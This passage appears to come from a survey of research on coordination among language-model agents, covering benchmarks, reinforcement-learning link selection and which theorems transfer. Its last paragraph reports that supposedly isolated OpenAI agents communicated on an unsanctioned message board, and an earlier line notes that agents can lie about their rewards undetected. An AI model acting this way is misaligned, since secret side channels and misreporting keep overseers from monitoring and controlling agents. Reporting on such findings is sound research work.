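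Grötschla and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on graphs of 20 to 100 agents. The success rate fell steadily as the graphs grew and was near zero on every task at 100 agents. The all-or-nothing scoring may explain part of this decline. If each agent independently gave a suitable answer 99% of the time, a team of 16 would succeed in 85% of runs and a team of 100 in 37%.

The transcripts show other causes. Some teams agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a strategy without telling their neighbours. Agents generally believed what they heard, including false claims about the graph. They also noticed conflicts between their neighbours and helped resolve them.

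### Is the graph to blame?

The models tested in AgentsNet date from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But the graph itself doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the colouring, matching and vertex-cover tasks with 16 agents. An ordinary program following a simple distributed algorithm solved every instance.

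Language-model agents then received parts of that algorithm. With pseudocode for its helper functions, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents typically left less than one conflicting link in the colouring task, down from about 2.5. In the matching task, however, the full pseudocode raised the typical error from about 1.3 links to 3.5.

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, kept the model fixed and varied the graph, with 4 to 100 agents. Colouring worked well on sparse graphs, with scores of 0.81 to 0.98 at 100 agents, though these scores appear to give partial credit. Agents reached consensus consistently only when every pair had a link, and then it took three rounds regardless of the number of agents. With 100 agents, consensus on this fully linked graph also used the fewest tokens (short chunks of text), about 2.6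 million, compared with 5.7 to 18 million on the sparse graphs, where agents talked for 11 to 19 rounds.

Orogat and colleagues blame sparse graphs for splitting the team into clusters that can't merge, but sparsity can't be the whole explanation. The agents had more than enough rounds for a message to cross the graph and a reply to come back. Several AgentsNet models also solved nearly all consensus tasks on the same kinds of graph, though with at most 16 agents. A fixed rule, such as "adopt the lowest value you have heard", would produce consensus on any connected graph.

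Newer models still struggle with more open-ended tasks. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), agents gather resources, meet at a site and build something together. On the hardest tasks that require synchronised actions, the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned 18% of the available reward, and the next best earned 9%.

A longer memory can make coordination worse. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) studied agents that form conventions in pairs. In decentralised networks, 99.6% of final pairings succeeded with a memory size of 2, but only 85.2% with a size of 10. Agents with long memories may hold on to conventions that their neighbours have dropped, just as old experience misleads independent learners.

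### All the data and the wrong answer

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, removed the restriction on links altogether. They split a task's data evenly among the agents and let any agent communicate with any other. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V3.1:

| Task | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine one result per agent, such as a maximum | 85% | 69% | 38% | 41% |
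| Combine data from adjacent agents, such as a running total | 62% | 28% | 17% | 14% |
| Reorganise all the data, such as sorting | 36% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Larger teams also had more data to process, so coordination failures don't explain the whole decline. To separate the two effects, the experimenters used another model, GPT-OSS-120B, and gave all the data to a single agent. On the hardest tasks, the single agent succeeded 80% of the time with the data for a team of two, while the team succeeded 41% of the time. With the data for a team of 50, the rates were 27% for the single agent and 0% for the team.

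In theory, a team whose members exchange free messages can do as well as one agent that sees everything. This assumes that every agent makes the best possible use of what it knows, which the Silo-Bench agents often didn't do. In 37% of the runs that Liu and colleagues classified, agents answered before they had enough information. One agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. In another run, 86 of 100 agents agreed on a value, while the other 14 submitted 11 other values. Some agents received all the data and then made an arithmetic mistake.

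### Learning whom to write to

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to choose the links. In *Agent Q-Mix*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) have three agents answer a question over two or three rounds. In each round, every agent picks one of six options:

- work alone
- send its text to everyone
- send it to one chosen agent
- collect text from everyone
- pass its answer to the next agent for checking
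- debate with one partner

Together these choices form the communication graph for that round. A small neural network scores the options and learns through QMIX, the CTDE method from the StarCraft experiments. The language models don't change. The reward is accuracy minus a penalty for token use.

QMIX requires that the team's value never falls when one agent's score rises. Each agent can then pick its own highest-scoring option, and these choices together maximise the estimated team value. However, this requirement prevents QMIX from representing some problems exactly. In the left-or-right game, going right is better for an agent only if its teammate goes right too, so no single score for "right" is correct.

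With GPT-OSS-120B, Agent Q-Mix averaged 72.7% on seven benchmarks in coding, reasoning and mathematics, compared with 68.6% for the best competing system and 48.7% for a single agent. Some other margins were small. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it scored 20.8% and its closest competitors scored 19.2%, a difference of four questions out of 250. When the experimenters replaced one agent with one that deliberately gave wrong answers, accuracy on a reasoning benchmark of only 70 questions fell by 2.9 points, or two questions, compared with 10 points for two competing methods.

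*TopoDIM* (2026) picks all the links between five agents at once. A central policy decides for each pair whether one agent should build on the other's answer, criticise it, debate it or ignore it. The training reward combines correct answers with variety in link types. Small networks, one per agent, then learn to imitate the central policy.

TopoDIM used 46% fewer tokens than earlier methods. Its average score with GPT-OSS-120B was 90.3%, compared with 89.0% for the best alternative. Choosing links at random lowered its score on a coding benchmark from 87.3% to 82.5%.

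The TopoDIM and Agent Q-Mix results are hard to reconcile. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent scored 74.8% in the TopoDIM tests, which used problems from 2023 to 2025. In the Agent Q-Mix tests, a single agent with the same model scored 23.3% on the 2025 problems, and the full Agent Q-Mix team scored 63.3%. The test settings must have differed a lot, perhaps in how much the model could write before answering. Some of Agent Q-Mix's gain in mathematics may therefore come from making up for settings that needlessly limited the single agent.

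Agent Q-Mix and TopoDIM both optimise centrally, and their decisions are only partly local. In Agent Q-Mix, a final node combines the agents' answers. TopoDIM forbids circular chains of links, which agents can avoid only if they know one another's choices or follow an agreed order.

### Training the language models themselves

*Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) argues for centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). A critic with access to the team's full transcript can detect waste that no single agent can observe, such as redundant reviews.

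*Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026) trains agents to write more useful messages. Several speakers each see a different view and write to a listener, which answers a question. For every question, the speakers produce several sets of messages. A set's reward $R$ is the probability that the listener assigns to the correct answer, and in one version of the method every speaker learns from the same signal:

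$$\frac{R-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If four sets earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the signals are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The speakers write separately, but training still pools their experience because they share one *adapter*, a small set of trainable parameters added to the base model.

In a decentralised version, each speaker could train its own adapter and average it with its neighbours' adapters. Averaging would be less risky if the speakers shared a base model. But each message would contain a whole adapter instead of a few sentences.

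### Which theorems carry over

Theorems that cover every possible policy also cover language models. No team of language models can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, and no filter can reliably expose an agent that lies about its own rewards. Messages travel one hop per round, whatever they contain, so the bound on distant agents' influence under discounting still holds as long as agents affect one another only along the graph. The faster decay under weak coupling probably doesn't hold, because agents can pass on an instruction word for word, like the agents in the copying line. A sentence from 20 hops away can then completely change what an agent does.

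Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for combining edits that holds whatever edits the agents propose. A coordinator tests each edit separately, sorts the program's modules into groups with no interaction edges inside any group, and applies the edits from the group with the largest total gain. With two groups, this keeps at least half of the summed gains. In the discount example, the coordinator applies the pricing and receipt edits and keeps 3 out of 5. But the guarantee requires a coordinator, an exact test of every edit and a known interaction graph.

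The convergence proofs are harder to transfer. A consensus step needs a fixed message format, because an agent can average numbers but not paragraphs. Trimming has the same problem, and it also requires the number of faulty agents to stay below a limit. If all agents share one model, a single flaw in that model can make them all faulty at once.

Guarantees for small action sets become useless if each possible message counts as an action. V-learning's bound grows in proportion to the number of actions, and a message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take $10^{500}$ forms. Agent Q-Mix and TopoDIM keep the action set small by learning only the links between agents.

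Most of the theorems also take the communication graph as given. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, puts the number of these agents at about 1,200. Agents may therefore use a different graph from the one a designer assumes.
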